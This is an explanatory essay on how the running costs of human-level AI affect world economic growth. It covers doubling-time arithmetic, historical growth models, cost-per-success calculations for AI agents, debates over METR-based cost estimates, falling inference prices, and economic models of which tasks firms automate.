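# Economic growth when human-level AI is expensive: running costs, bottlenecks and the doubling time of world output

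## Growth rates, doubling times and what "expensive" AI means

World output grows when more people work, when they have more machines, and when they learn better ways of doing things. Machines and knowledge can accumulate quickly, but the number of workers grows slowly because raising and training one takes about two decades. Human-level AI, which could do essentially all the work people do, would loosen that limit. Since the 1990s, economists have been modelling how fast output might then grow.

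How much human-level AI affects economic growth depends a good deal on what it costs to run. If a system matches a skilled worker but costs so much that almost nobody uses it, output barely changes at first. Later growth depends on how quickly the cost falls and on what else is scarce: chips, electric power, tasks that only people can do, new ideas from research, and the time firms need to change how they work.

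### From growth rates to doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, after adjusting for inflation. If GWP grows at a rate g each year, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its starting size. Setting that multiple equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At low growth rates, ln(1 + g) is close to g, so dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years. This shortcut is inaccurate at the rates discussed in debates about AI. For growth of 100% a year, it gives 0.7 years, but the true doubling time is one year.

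| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size of the economy after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Doubling times can mislead when growth is fast. Going from 3% to 10% growth shortens the doubling time by sixteen years, while going from 30% to 100% shortens it by less than two, yet the second change raises output far more over a decade. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses "explosive growth" for GWP growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present pace. The table includes a row for 19% growth, which doubles output in four years, because some forecasters ask whether output will double over four years before it first doubles in one.

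The world economy is growing at close to the rate in the top row. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, expects growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). At those rates, output doubles in 22 and 21 years. Cormann (2026), the OECD's Secretary-General, reported in June that growth in 2025 was 3.4%. The OECD also thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. If the full 0.6 points were added to world growth of 3.3%, the doubling time would drop from 21 years to 18, a large gain by the standards of economic policy but far from explosive growth.

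Output per person in the United States, which economists often treat as the technological frontier, has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, doubling every 35 years. Total world output grows faster because its growth also includes population growth and the catching-up of poorer countries.

### The long record

Growth of 3% a year is recent. In the historical series that Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Output doubles about every 2,300, 230 and 23 years at those rates. The first tenfold acceleration took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so simply extending the pattern gives 30% growth within decades.

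Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, turned that intuition into a statistical model fitted to GWP estimates reaching back to 10,000 BCE. The core of the model is that the growth rate rises in proportion to GWP raised to a power B, for which his preferred estimate is 0.55. Leaving random shocks aside, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long as the one before. A doubling that takes 20 years is followed by one of 14, then 9, then 6, and the endless series adds up to only 63 years, so output reaches infinity at a finite date. In Roodman's median projection, that date is 2047. He does not take the infinity literally, since it would violate the laws of physics, but he takes it as a hint that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look.

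The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, read the record as a few long eras of steady growth with abrupt changes of speed between them. His simplest model adds up four exponential curves:

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 2,000,000 BCE | 230,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 4700 BCE | 860 years | 0.08% |
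| (no clear interpretation) | 1730 | 58 years | 1.2% |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 4.7% |

Hanson then asked how quickly output would double in a further growth mode if growth sped up by as much as it did in one of the earlier transitions. This model gives a doubling time of between two and a half weeks and four years. He preferred a second model, which has only three modes and allows an old mode and a new one to reinforce each other. It gives a doubling time of about two weeks.

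That is a wide range to get from one data series, and the preferred model fits recent growth poorly. It has industry overtaking the older mode in 2020, with an eventual doubling time of 6.3 years, which implies that output around 2020 should have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years. By Roodman's count, GWP took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. The preferred model also did worse in Hanson's own check, which used only data up to 1900 to predict the rise in output over the twentieth century. The four-curve model gave a 35-fold rise and the preferred model a 22-fold rise, compared with an actual rise of 37-fold.

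Whether economic growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps remains an open question. In the discussion under Benjamin Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman conceded that the jumps may be real, because his smooth model, fitted to data up to 1700, does not easily explain how large the economy had become by 1820. He also called the data so bad that complex mathematics may add little to a verbal argument. Most of the early GWP figures are population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per head.

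Both camps have to explain why the acceleration stopped. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes that the acceleration slowed during the twentieth century and reversed over the last fifty years. In Davidson's explanation, for most of history more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke from about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems can stand in for people in both production and research, extra output can buy extra "workers" and the loop closes again. This mechanism is a better reason to take fast growth seriously than any extrapolated curve, but it works only if AI is cheap enough for extra output to buy a lot of AI labour.

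### Can it do the work, is it affordable, is it used?

The term "human-level AI" does not specify how much the AI costs. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) asks whether a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year should count, and distinguishes AI that is human-level "at any cost" from AI that is human-level "at human cost". In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) argued that the first could plausibly come years before the second and should matter much less to the economy. She also argued that people confuse the two because they lack separate terms for them.

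Published definitions of human-level AI differ on whether they include cost. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 asked about machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", which includes cost, and then told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define artificial general intelligence as the ability to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. This definition includes neither cost nor physical work, so a forecast date for one milestone does not apply to the other. Here, human-level AI means AI that can do all work, at whatever cost, unless a source means cognitive work only.

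An AI system is capable of checking a firm's accounts if it can do so to the required standard. Whether it is affordable depends on the cost ratio, which is the running cost of the AI divided by the cost of a person doing the same job. If an accountant charges $500 and the AI run costs $5,000, the ratio is 10 and the firm keeps the accountant. Even at a ratio of one half, the firm may not switch, because the law requires a human signature or because nobody has reorganised the office around the new tool. The second obstacle is common at present. According to Xinhua, the OECD finds that fewer than 10% of individuals use AI every day, and that most firms that have adopted it have not yet rebuilt their business processes around it.

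The ratio of a machine's running cost to a worker's wage can fall because the machine gets cheaper or because wages rise. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines able to do all work exist at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if the machines never get cheaper. If wages rise 2% a year and the running cost stays fixed, a ratio of 10 takes about 116 years to reach 1. If the running cost halves every year, it takes a little over three years. The running cost of the ten-billion-dollar system would have to halve nearly seventeen times to match a worker who costs $100,000 a year.

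Running cost is the cost of having a trained system do a piece of work. Training cost, the cost of creating the system, is separate and is spread over all the work the system does. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson imagined a machine copy of a human brain that costs many billions of dollars to build, while its first duplicate costs millions and its millionth perhaps thousands or less. For a hypothetical case closer to today's AI, suppose training costs $10 billion and the system then does an hour's worth of human work for $20. Training adds $10,000 to the cost of each hour if the system does a million hours of work, but only $1 if it does ten billion. The running cost stays at $20 an hour unless chips or software improve. Once the developer has paid for training, any job that pays more than $20 an hour is worth taking, so running cost determines which jobs the AI does.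 In the sense that matters for growth, "expensive" AI is AI with a high running cost compared with the cost of the people it could replace.

### Production, substitution, and one-time gains

Economists describe an economy with a production function, a rule that gives the output from any combination of inputs such as labour, capital (machines and buildings) and technology. Suppose a bakery's output depends on ovens and bakers in the standard Cobb–Douglas form, with a weight of one third on ovens and two thirds on bakers. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling only the ovens raises it by 26%. Each further oven adds less than the last because the same bakers have to run more ovens. For the same reason, adding ordinary machines cannot keep a whole economy growing without more workers or better technology.

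How fast they run down depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Taxis and drivers have an elasticity near zero, since a driver can't use a second car at the same time. Gas and electric heating have a high elasticity. The elasticity matters a lot when one input becomes very plentiful, as AI might. Suppose two inputs have equal weight, and one increases 100-fold while the other stays fixed. Under the usual formula with a constant elasticity, output does not quite double at an elasticity of 0.5, and no further increase in the plentiful input can push it past double. Output rises tenfold at an elasticity of 1, about thirtyfold at 2, and about fiftyfold if the inputs are perfect substitutes.

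Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1, so scarce labour holds output back. AI that could replace workers would push it above 1, and capital could then drive growth by itself, with machines making more machines. But Hanson points out in the IEEE Spectrum article that a person and a machine may be substitutes at any single task while the tasks are complements. For example, a better engine design is worth more when somebody also builds, ships and repairs the engine. An economy can therefore have a high elasticity within each task and a low one between tasks. Much of the disagreement among economists about AI is over whether substitution within tasks or complementarity between them will dominate.

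Even a very large gain in output need not change the long-run growth rate. A level effect raises output once. If AI lifts output by 10% in a single year, in an economy that otherwise grows at 3%, growth that year is about 13%. The next year, growth returns to 3% and the doubling time to 23 years. Output stays 10% higher than it would have been, which puts the economy about three years ahead. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. A rise from 3% to 4% cuts the doubling time to under 18 years, and after about ten years output is higher than it would be with the one-time 10% gain.

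While a level effect is arriving, the statistics cannot easily tell it from a growth effect. Suppose AI will eventually make the world ten times richer than it would otherwise have been, and then stop adding anything. The growth rates people live through depend on how long the change takes:

| Tenfold gain spread over | Growth from the gain alone | Growth with 3% underneath | Doubling time with 3% underneath |
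|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 58% a year | 63% a year | 1.4 years |
| 15 years | 17% a year | 20% a year | 3.8 years |
| 50 years | 4.7% a year | 7.9% a year | 9.2 years |

In every row of the table, the world ends up with the same AI and the same tenfold gain from it. Only the growth in the first row counts as explosive, and some fast-growing countries have already matched the rate in the last. High running costs, too few chips and slow adoption all slow growth towards the rates in the lower rows. For growth to exceed 30% a year, the whole tenfold gain would have to arrive in just under ten years.

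## What it costs to have AI do an hour of human work

The cost ratio compares what an AI and a person each cost to do the same piece of work. "An hour of human work" means a task that takes a competent person an hour, however long the AI takes. The person's cost is easy to estimate from wages and overheads. The AI's cost is harder to estimate because developers charge for computation, while the customer wants finished work. When an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line) fails, the run can cost as much as a successful one, and someone usually has to check whether it succeeded.

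### From the price of a run to the price of a result

Suppose a run costs a in computation and succeeds with probability p. A success then takes 1/p runs on average, so the computation for each success costs a/p. Somebody also has to check each run, at a cost v. The checker misses a share m of the failures, and each missed failure does damage L when it surfaces later. Over many runs, the full cost of each success is

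C = (a + v + (1 − p) × m × L) / p

and the cost ratio is C divided by what a person would cost.

Suppose a software task takes an engineer two hours at $120 an hour, or $240. Each AI run at the task costs $8, and half of the runs succeed. Checking a run takes 15 minutes of the engineer's time, or $30. One in ten failed runs gets past the check and costs $400 to trace and repair.

| What the calculation includes | Cost per success | Cost ratio |
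|---|---|---|
| The price of a single run | $8 | 0.03 |
| Failed runs as well | $16 | 0.07 |
| Human checking as well | $76 | 0.32 |
| Missed failures as well | $116 | 0.48 |

Most of the final cost comes from checking and repairs. If the AI were free, the ratio would fall only to 0.42, whereas a success rate of 90% would cut it to 0.19. Free automatic tests that caught every failure would cut it to 0.07, which helps explain why programmers adopted agents early. Where checking a result takes nearly as long as producing it, a cheap AI run saves little.

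Success rates also differ a lot between jobs that look similar. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models. If an attempt costs the same in both cases, each successful coding task costs about three times as much as each successful monitoring task.

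The formula assumes that a second run is as likely to succeed as the first, but agents tend to fail again on tasks they have already failed. In the extreme case, the agent in the example would always succeed on half of the tasks and always fail on the rest. The firm should then try each task once and hand the failures to the engineer, at an average cost of $178 per task, or 74% of the cost of using the engineer alone. Trying the agent first still saves money as long as it succeeds on more than about 28% of tasks.

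In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), failed attempts made up nearly all of the cost. Five models each made one attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two and reached the limit on the other 66. Those failures cost $19,800, or $9,900 per success. The true figure is higher, because the researchers had to meter the unreleased model at another model's prices, which turned out to be too low. The cost per success can't be compared with the cost of human work, because no person had resolved the conjectures.

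Failures raise costs even more on long tasks. If an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work and succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, it will succeed on a quarter of four-hour tasks, 6% of eight-hour tasks and 0.4% of sixteen-hour tasks. At $4 of computation per hour of human work, one run at a sixteen-hour task costs $64, but a success takes 256 runs on average and costs $16,384, against $1,920 for the engineer. Halving the price of computation would halve the $16,384, while an agent that succeeded on half of four-hour tasks would cut it to $1,024. Real success rates may fall more slowly, and firms can split some long jobs into short ones and check each piece. Still, for long tasks, reliability affects the cost ratio much more than the price of computation does.

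These calculations all use an American wage. A developer's list prices are much the same everywhere, while wages vary by country. If an engineer costs $15 an hour, and checking and repairs are proportionally cheaper, the cost ratio in the two-hour example rises from 0.48 to 0.95. An agent that halves the cost of a job in the United States may therefore save almost nothing in a poorer country, so estimates based on American salaries overstate how affordable AI is across the world economy.

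### Ord's estimate from METR's chart

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, times people on a set of tasks and then runs agents on the same tasks. It then calculates each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Horizons have grown from seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to hours for the leading models of 2025. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this trend doesn't account for the cost of running the agents. Over the same years, models had become about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task.

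AI can remain competitive with human workers even if the cost of the longest tasks it can do rises. If horizons triple every year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the cost per hour of human work stays the same. AI becomes more expensive relative to people only if the cost grows faster than the horizon. Ord therefore wanted to know the "hourly" cost, which is the cost of running an agent on a task at the edge of its ability divided by the hours a person would need.

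To be sure of finding each model's best performance, METR often let agents run long after they had stopped improving, so its actual spending would overstate the cost of that performance. Ord therefore used a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows, on logarithmic scales, how each model's horizon rises with the amount it may spend per task. Points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left.

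For each model, Ord found the cheapest of these lines that touches its curve and called the point where they meet the sweet spot. Past it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon than the dollar before. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%, though he acknowledged that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
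|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | about $120 | about $120 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 | $13 |

Hiring a person for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task, but the cost of using a model rises much faster than the length of the task. The figures for GPT-5 imply a cost of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, which is 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical uses of agents will lag further and further behind METR's trend.

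Ord doubted some of the data because OpenAI's models looked oddly expensive next to those of Anthropic and xAI, and METR seemed to have estimated their prices from o1, an older and costly model. The true costs could be several times lower, so he warned against relying on the finding that o3 and GPT-5 cost as much as a person. This uncertainty also weakens his evidence for an upward trend, because much of the slope comes from those two models.

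### The reply, and why the two methods disagree

Ord's critics began by distinguishing a higher total cost from a higher cost relative to human labor. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks use more computation just as they use more paid hours. AI becomes more expensive relative to people only if it needs more computation for tasks of the same length. The discussion under Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes testing this directly by checking whether inference costs (the costs of running a model) double faster than horizons do, and links to a detailed reanalysis of METR's data.

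The 2026 reanalysis uses individual runs instead of Ord's curves. For each model, it selects successful runs on tasks about as long as the model's 50% horizon. It estimates each run's cost from its token count and market prices, then divides by the human cost of the same task. The median ratio is about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among successful runs, longer tasks did not have higher ratios than shorter ones.

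The reanalysis also calculates an "affordable" horizon, the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost. Since 2024, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. The pace is nearly the same with no cap on spending as with a cap at one thirty-second of the human cost. If progress had depended on rising spending, a tight cap should have slowed it.

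The two analyses use the same organisation's data, but their results differ by a factor of ten or more. Ord's method divides the most a model may spend on any task by the model's time horizon, whereas the reanalysis uses what the model actually spent on tasks of a given length. Suppose an agent completes most two-hour tasks for $2 each and a few ten-hour tasks for $40 each. No task costs more than $4 per hour of human work. METR calculates the horizon from tasks of every length, so allowing the $40 runs lengthens it only a little, perhaps from 1.8 hours to 2. Ord's method then divides $40 by 2 hours and gets $20 an hour.

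Something like this happened with GPT-5. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Beyond $10, most of the further rise in the horizon came from successes on tasks that take people four to sixteen hours. Across models, Ord's method gives hourly costs between 9 and 64 times the median for successful runs. Because the error varies so much between models, it can easily create or hide a trend.

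The 3% figure has its own bias, because it covers only successful runs. Agents are more likely to succeed on tasks that are easy for them, and those tasks tend to be cheap. Suppose a firm runs an agent ten times on a two-hour task and gets five successes at $2 each and five failures at $30 each. The median success costs $2, but the firm has paid $160 in total, or $32 per success. Including failed runs in the reanalysis raises the median for OpenAI's early reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and o3), whose failed runs were expensive, but barely changes it for most others.

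The median cost also understates what a firm pays per run over thousands of runs, because the expensive runs make up much of the total. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on complete physics research projects, the median run by GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting cost $15. The mean was $27, and one run in twenty cost more than $90.

Neither analysis includes the cost of human checking or missed failures. Both are also limited by METR's tasks, which are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. It is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor who doesn't know the background could do in that time, and agents do worse on messier work.

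The reanalysis is more convincing about the trend because it uses more and newer models, measures costs actually incurred, and reaches a result that holds under the cap on spending. The 3% figure, however, is closer to a minimum than to the cost of finished work. When half of attempts succeed and failures cost as much as successes, computation alone comes to 6%, and the two-hour example shows how much checking can add. Ord's concern also still applies to a firm that needs a particular long task done and cannot choose only the tasks its agent can do cheaply.

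### What AI work cost in late 2026

AI can now do some well-defined expert work for almost nothing. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists that would each typically take a world expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right at an average cost of under $3 each. If an expert's day costs $1,200, the ratio of AI cost to human cost is about 0.0025 for a problem that takes a full day.

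The researchers had answers to check against, which a working physicist would not have. If the physicist spends two hours confirming each result, the ratio rises a hundredfold, to about 0.26. Chandra and colleagues also describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known methods extend an existing result. The $3 does not include the earlier work of choosing the question and turning it into a calculation.

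On open-ended problems, the ratio depends on the budget. METR (2026) proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each further 1% gain takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

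METR then gave agents more than $10,000 per run. Two older models made no gains that held up when rechecked. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%, so the better agent's cost ratio at that budget was above 2.5. An agent soon uses up the kinds of improvement it can find, so running it again does not double the gain.

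The human estimate is rough and covers only labour, whereas experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks that its set-up ran experiments wastefully, but that cheaper experiments would not change the horizons much. METR did not test the models released that summer.

Newer models did better in a different test. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 experts and the models the same eight problems in AI research. The person or model being tested chose and interpreted the experiments, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the chip time, at about one thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The confidence interval is wide, and Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick, easily checked results. NanoGPT contestants had already put about $250,000 worth of effort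 into their problem, which leaves few easy gains for anyone. The two results are consistent if agents are very cheap on new problems with quick feedback and expensive on problems that people have already worked on extensively. Improvement in the models between July and October probably also explains part of the difference.

A cheap agent may also need expensive equipment. In *Athanor* (2026), agents spent four days running experiments on how to improve a language model after its initial training. The campaign cost about $11,800. Running the agents cost $1,074, or 9% of the total, and the rest paid for 3,086 hours of chip time. If people had charged $20,000 for the same thinking and used the same chips, the cost ratio for the thinking would be 0.05, but the whole campaign would still cost 38% as much with agents as with people. When work needs laboratories, machinery or large amounts of computing,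 the percentage saved on the whole job is much smaller than the percentage saved on labour.

GitHub, which hosts software code, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer, supported by a team, drove most of the work, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that means five people at $250,000 each a year, the AI bill was 5 to 10% of the old cost. The lead engineer's time would add about $73,000 at the same rate, before counting anyone else's. The comparison depends on one person's guess about how long a team would have taken. A rewrite also suits agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do and makes the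 result easy to check.

### When the AI bill exceeds the salary

At OpenAI, spending on AI agents is now comparable to pay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $576,000 over a year of 240 working days. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen, which would be $5.5 million a year. Fortune (2026) reported a median just above $600 a day in mid-August, so the median rose about fourfold within a few months. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply the figure by 4,096, so this pace cannot last long.

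A large AI bill does not imply a high cost ratio, because the money may buy many hours' worth of human work. At $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of a person's time. At a cost ratio of 3%, it would buy the equivalent of more than 500 hours, or about 67 people working an eight-hour day. A typical researcher seems unlikely to get that much useful work from agents each day. Some of the money presumably goes on failed runs, duplicate attempts, or work that nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI also runs its own models, so its actual cost differs from the list price. We can infer from the bills that one employer finds it worthwhile to buy AI labour on the scale of its payroll, but not how much human work it gets in return.

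### How fast running costs fall

The price of a fixed AI capability, such as solving a given set of mathematics problems, has moved differently from the price of the best capability on sale. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares this to model-year pricing, in which last year's abilities become cheap while the newest stay expensive.

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely between tasks. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks and found that it fell about five- to tenfold a year. This measure is a better guide to running costs than the price per token, because a model with cheap tokens may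 use many more of them.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to find out why prices fell. A price can drop because chips improve, because software needs less computation for the same result, or because sellers accept lower profits. To limit the effect of changing profits, they looked at models that anyone may download and host, because competition keeps the prices of these models close to costs. After accounting for better chips, they attributed about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

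Chips improve much more slowly than algorithms, with the computation that a dollar buys rising by something like 30 to 40% a year. Combined with a threefold gain from algorithms, that would cut running costs about fourfold a year. Any faster fall in prices must have another source, and thinner margins are a likely one. Margins can't keep shrinking once prices reach costs, so it would be unwise to extend a tenfold yearly fall in prices far into the future.

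| What falls | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token at equal performance, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | at least 3.3-fold | 7 months or less |
| Price of equal benchmark results (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months |
| Part due to algorithms (Gundlach and colleagues) | about 3-fold | 8 months |
| Price of a fixed amount of computation (chips alone) | about 1.35-fold | 28 months |

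Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a larger gain in algorithmic efficiency, about sixfold a year. Their estimate concerns the computation needed to train a model to a given capability, and running costs may not fall as fast. If a developer enlarges a model and its training text in the same proportion, as is common, training computation grows with the square of the model's size, while the cost of each token grows in proportion to the size. A sixfold saving in training then cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. That is fairly close to the threefold figure from Gundlach and colleagues, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

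In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Smaller training runs often mean smaller models, which cost less to run, but Kaplan's figures do not measure running costs directly.

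The best performance has not become cheap in the same way. In *FrontierPhysics*, the average run cost $27 with GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting and $0.68 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model from an earlier generation. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest effort setting to its highest increased the average cost from $2.79 to $10.35. Developers sell the strongest performance partly by letting models compute for longer, which can keep the price of the best results high even as each token gets cheaper.

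Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to a related argument by Ord, that recent training methods help mainly by getting models to use longer outputs, so customers have to keep paying for more computation to benefit. Epoch AI agrees that this is a useful way to see the problem, but argues that the evidence on such training is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. A new ability would then be expensive only temporarily. If its cost fell fourfold each year, a cost ratio of 10 would drop to 1 in under two years. The human part of the cost, which includes checking and repairs, does not fall at that rate.

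## Which work is automated while AI is expensive

A firm that minimizes costs gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. While AI is expensive, firms therefore automate only the tasks that AI does more cheaply than a worker, and people keep doing a lot of work that AI could do.

### The cheaper-factor rule

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, include human checking in this rule. Suppose a task takes a person one hour at a wage w. An AI needs k units of compute to do it, counting retries, at a price of p per unit. A person then spends v hours reviewing and correcting the result. The task costs the firm

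min { w, pk + wv }

so the firm uses AI only if k is below (1 − v)w / p.

Suppose a task takes a person an hour, the wage is $60 an hour, checking the AI's work takes a quarter of an hour, and chip time costs $3 an hour. AI is then cheaper for tasks that need less than 15 chip-hours. If the price of chip time triples to $9, the cutoff drops to 5 chip-hours, and tasks that need between 5 and 15 go back to people, although AI can do them as well as before. A higher wage raises the cutoff. At $240 an hour and the original chip price, it is 60 chip-hours, so expensive AI tends to enter well-paid work first.

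Firms also compete for chips. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the price of compute rises as firms buy more of it, so firms that automate one kind of work make it more expensive to automate the rest.

A firm can also automate part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied 420 tasks in the United States that involve looking at things, such as inspecting products, where computer vision might help. They asked 3,778 people who knew the work how accurate it had to be, and ran experiments to estimate the cost of each level of accuracy. Good accuracy was fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy could cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest arrangement was often for AI to do some of the work and a person the rest. For firms that deploy their own systems, the work worth automating accounted for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks.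 That share rises sharply if one provider serves every firm, because the development cost is spread over many users. The 11% figure is therefore a poor guide to work for which a firm can rent a general-purpose model.

Employers' limits on AI spending illustrate the rule. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (June 2026) reported that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool after overspending its AI budget. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also set caps. Staff at these companies were evidently using AI in ways that their employers did not think worth the price.

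A company may cap its spending on AI even when AI costs much less than its employees. Willison (2026) calculated that an Uber engineer with two tools could still spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for the company's American software engineers. A few teams spend far more. A vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia said in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) that his team's compute cost much more than its employees, though a team that develops AI presumably uses much of its compute for experiments.

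The rule compares the cost of using AI for a task with the cost of the person who would otherwise do it, so firms can still follow the rule when they automate tasks that are expensive for AI to do. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that businesses used Anthropic's models more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet dominated usage. Anthropic concluded that cost hardly affects what firms automate, but programmers are expensive too. The data also cover only tasks that firms chose to pay for, so they omit any that were too expensive to automate.

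### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies the same choice to a whole economy. For each type of work ω, the amount done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

where L is human labour, Q is compute, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is 1,000 for bookkeeping, then 1,000 units of compute do as much bookkeeping as one worker. An infinite α means that AI cannot do the work at all.

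Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every type of work, including physical work. This is his definition of artificial general intelligence, and it corresponds to human-level AI at any cost, so α may be enormous. He also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit. Firms then automate a task once α units of compute cost less than the wage.

The outcome depends on whether the work is a bottleneck. Work is a bottleneck if keeping its amount fixed would eventually stop output from growing or make the work's price rise without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, growing food, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. He suggests hospitality, the arts, judicial work and perhaps academic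 economics as examples.

If only people do a bottleneck task, its price keeps rising as the rest of the economy expands. Eventually the price exceeds any finite cost of compute, and AI takes over at least part of the task. The price of supplementary work may never rise that far. People may keep some supplementary jobs permanently because the compute needed to replace them is worth more elsewhere.

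### Gradual and jagged transitions

In a compute-binding transition, AI can already do the work, but compute is too scarce to make automation worthwhile everywhere. In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for software that can do the work.

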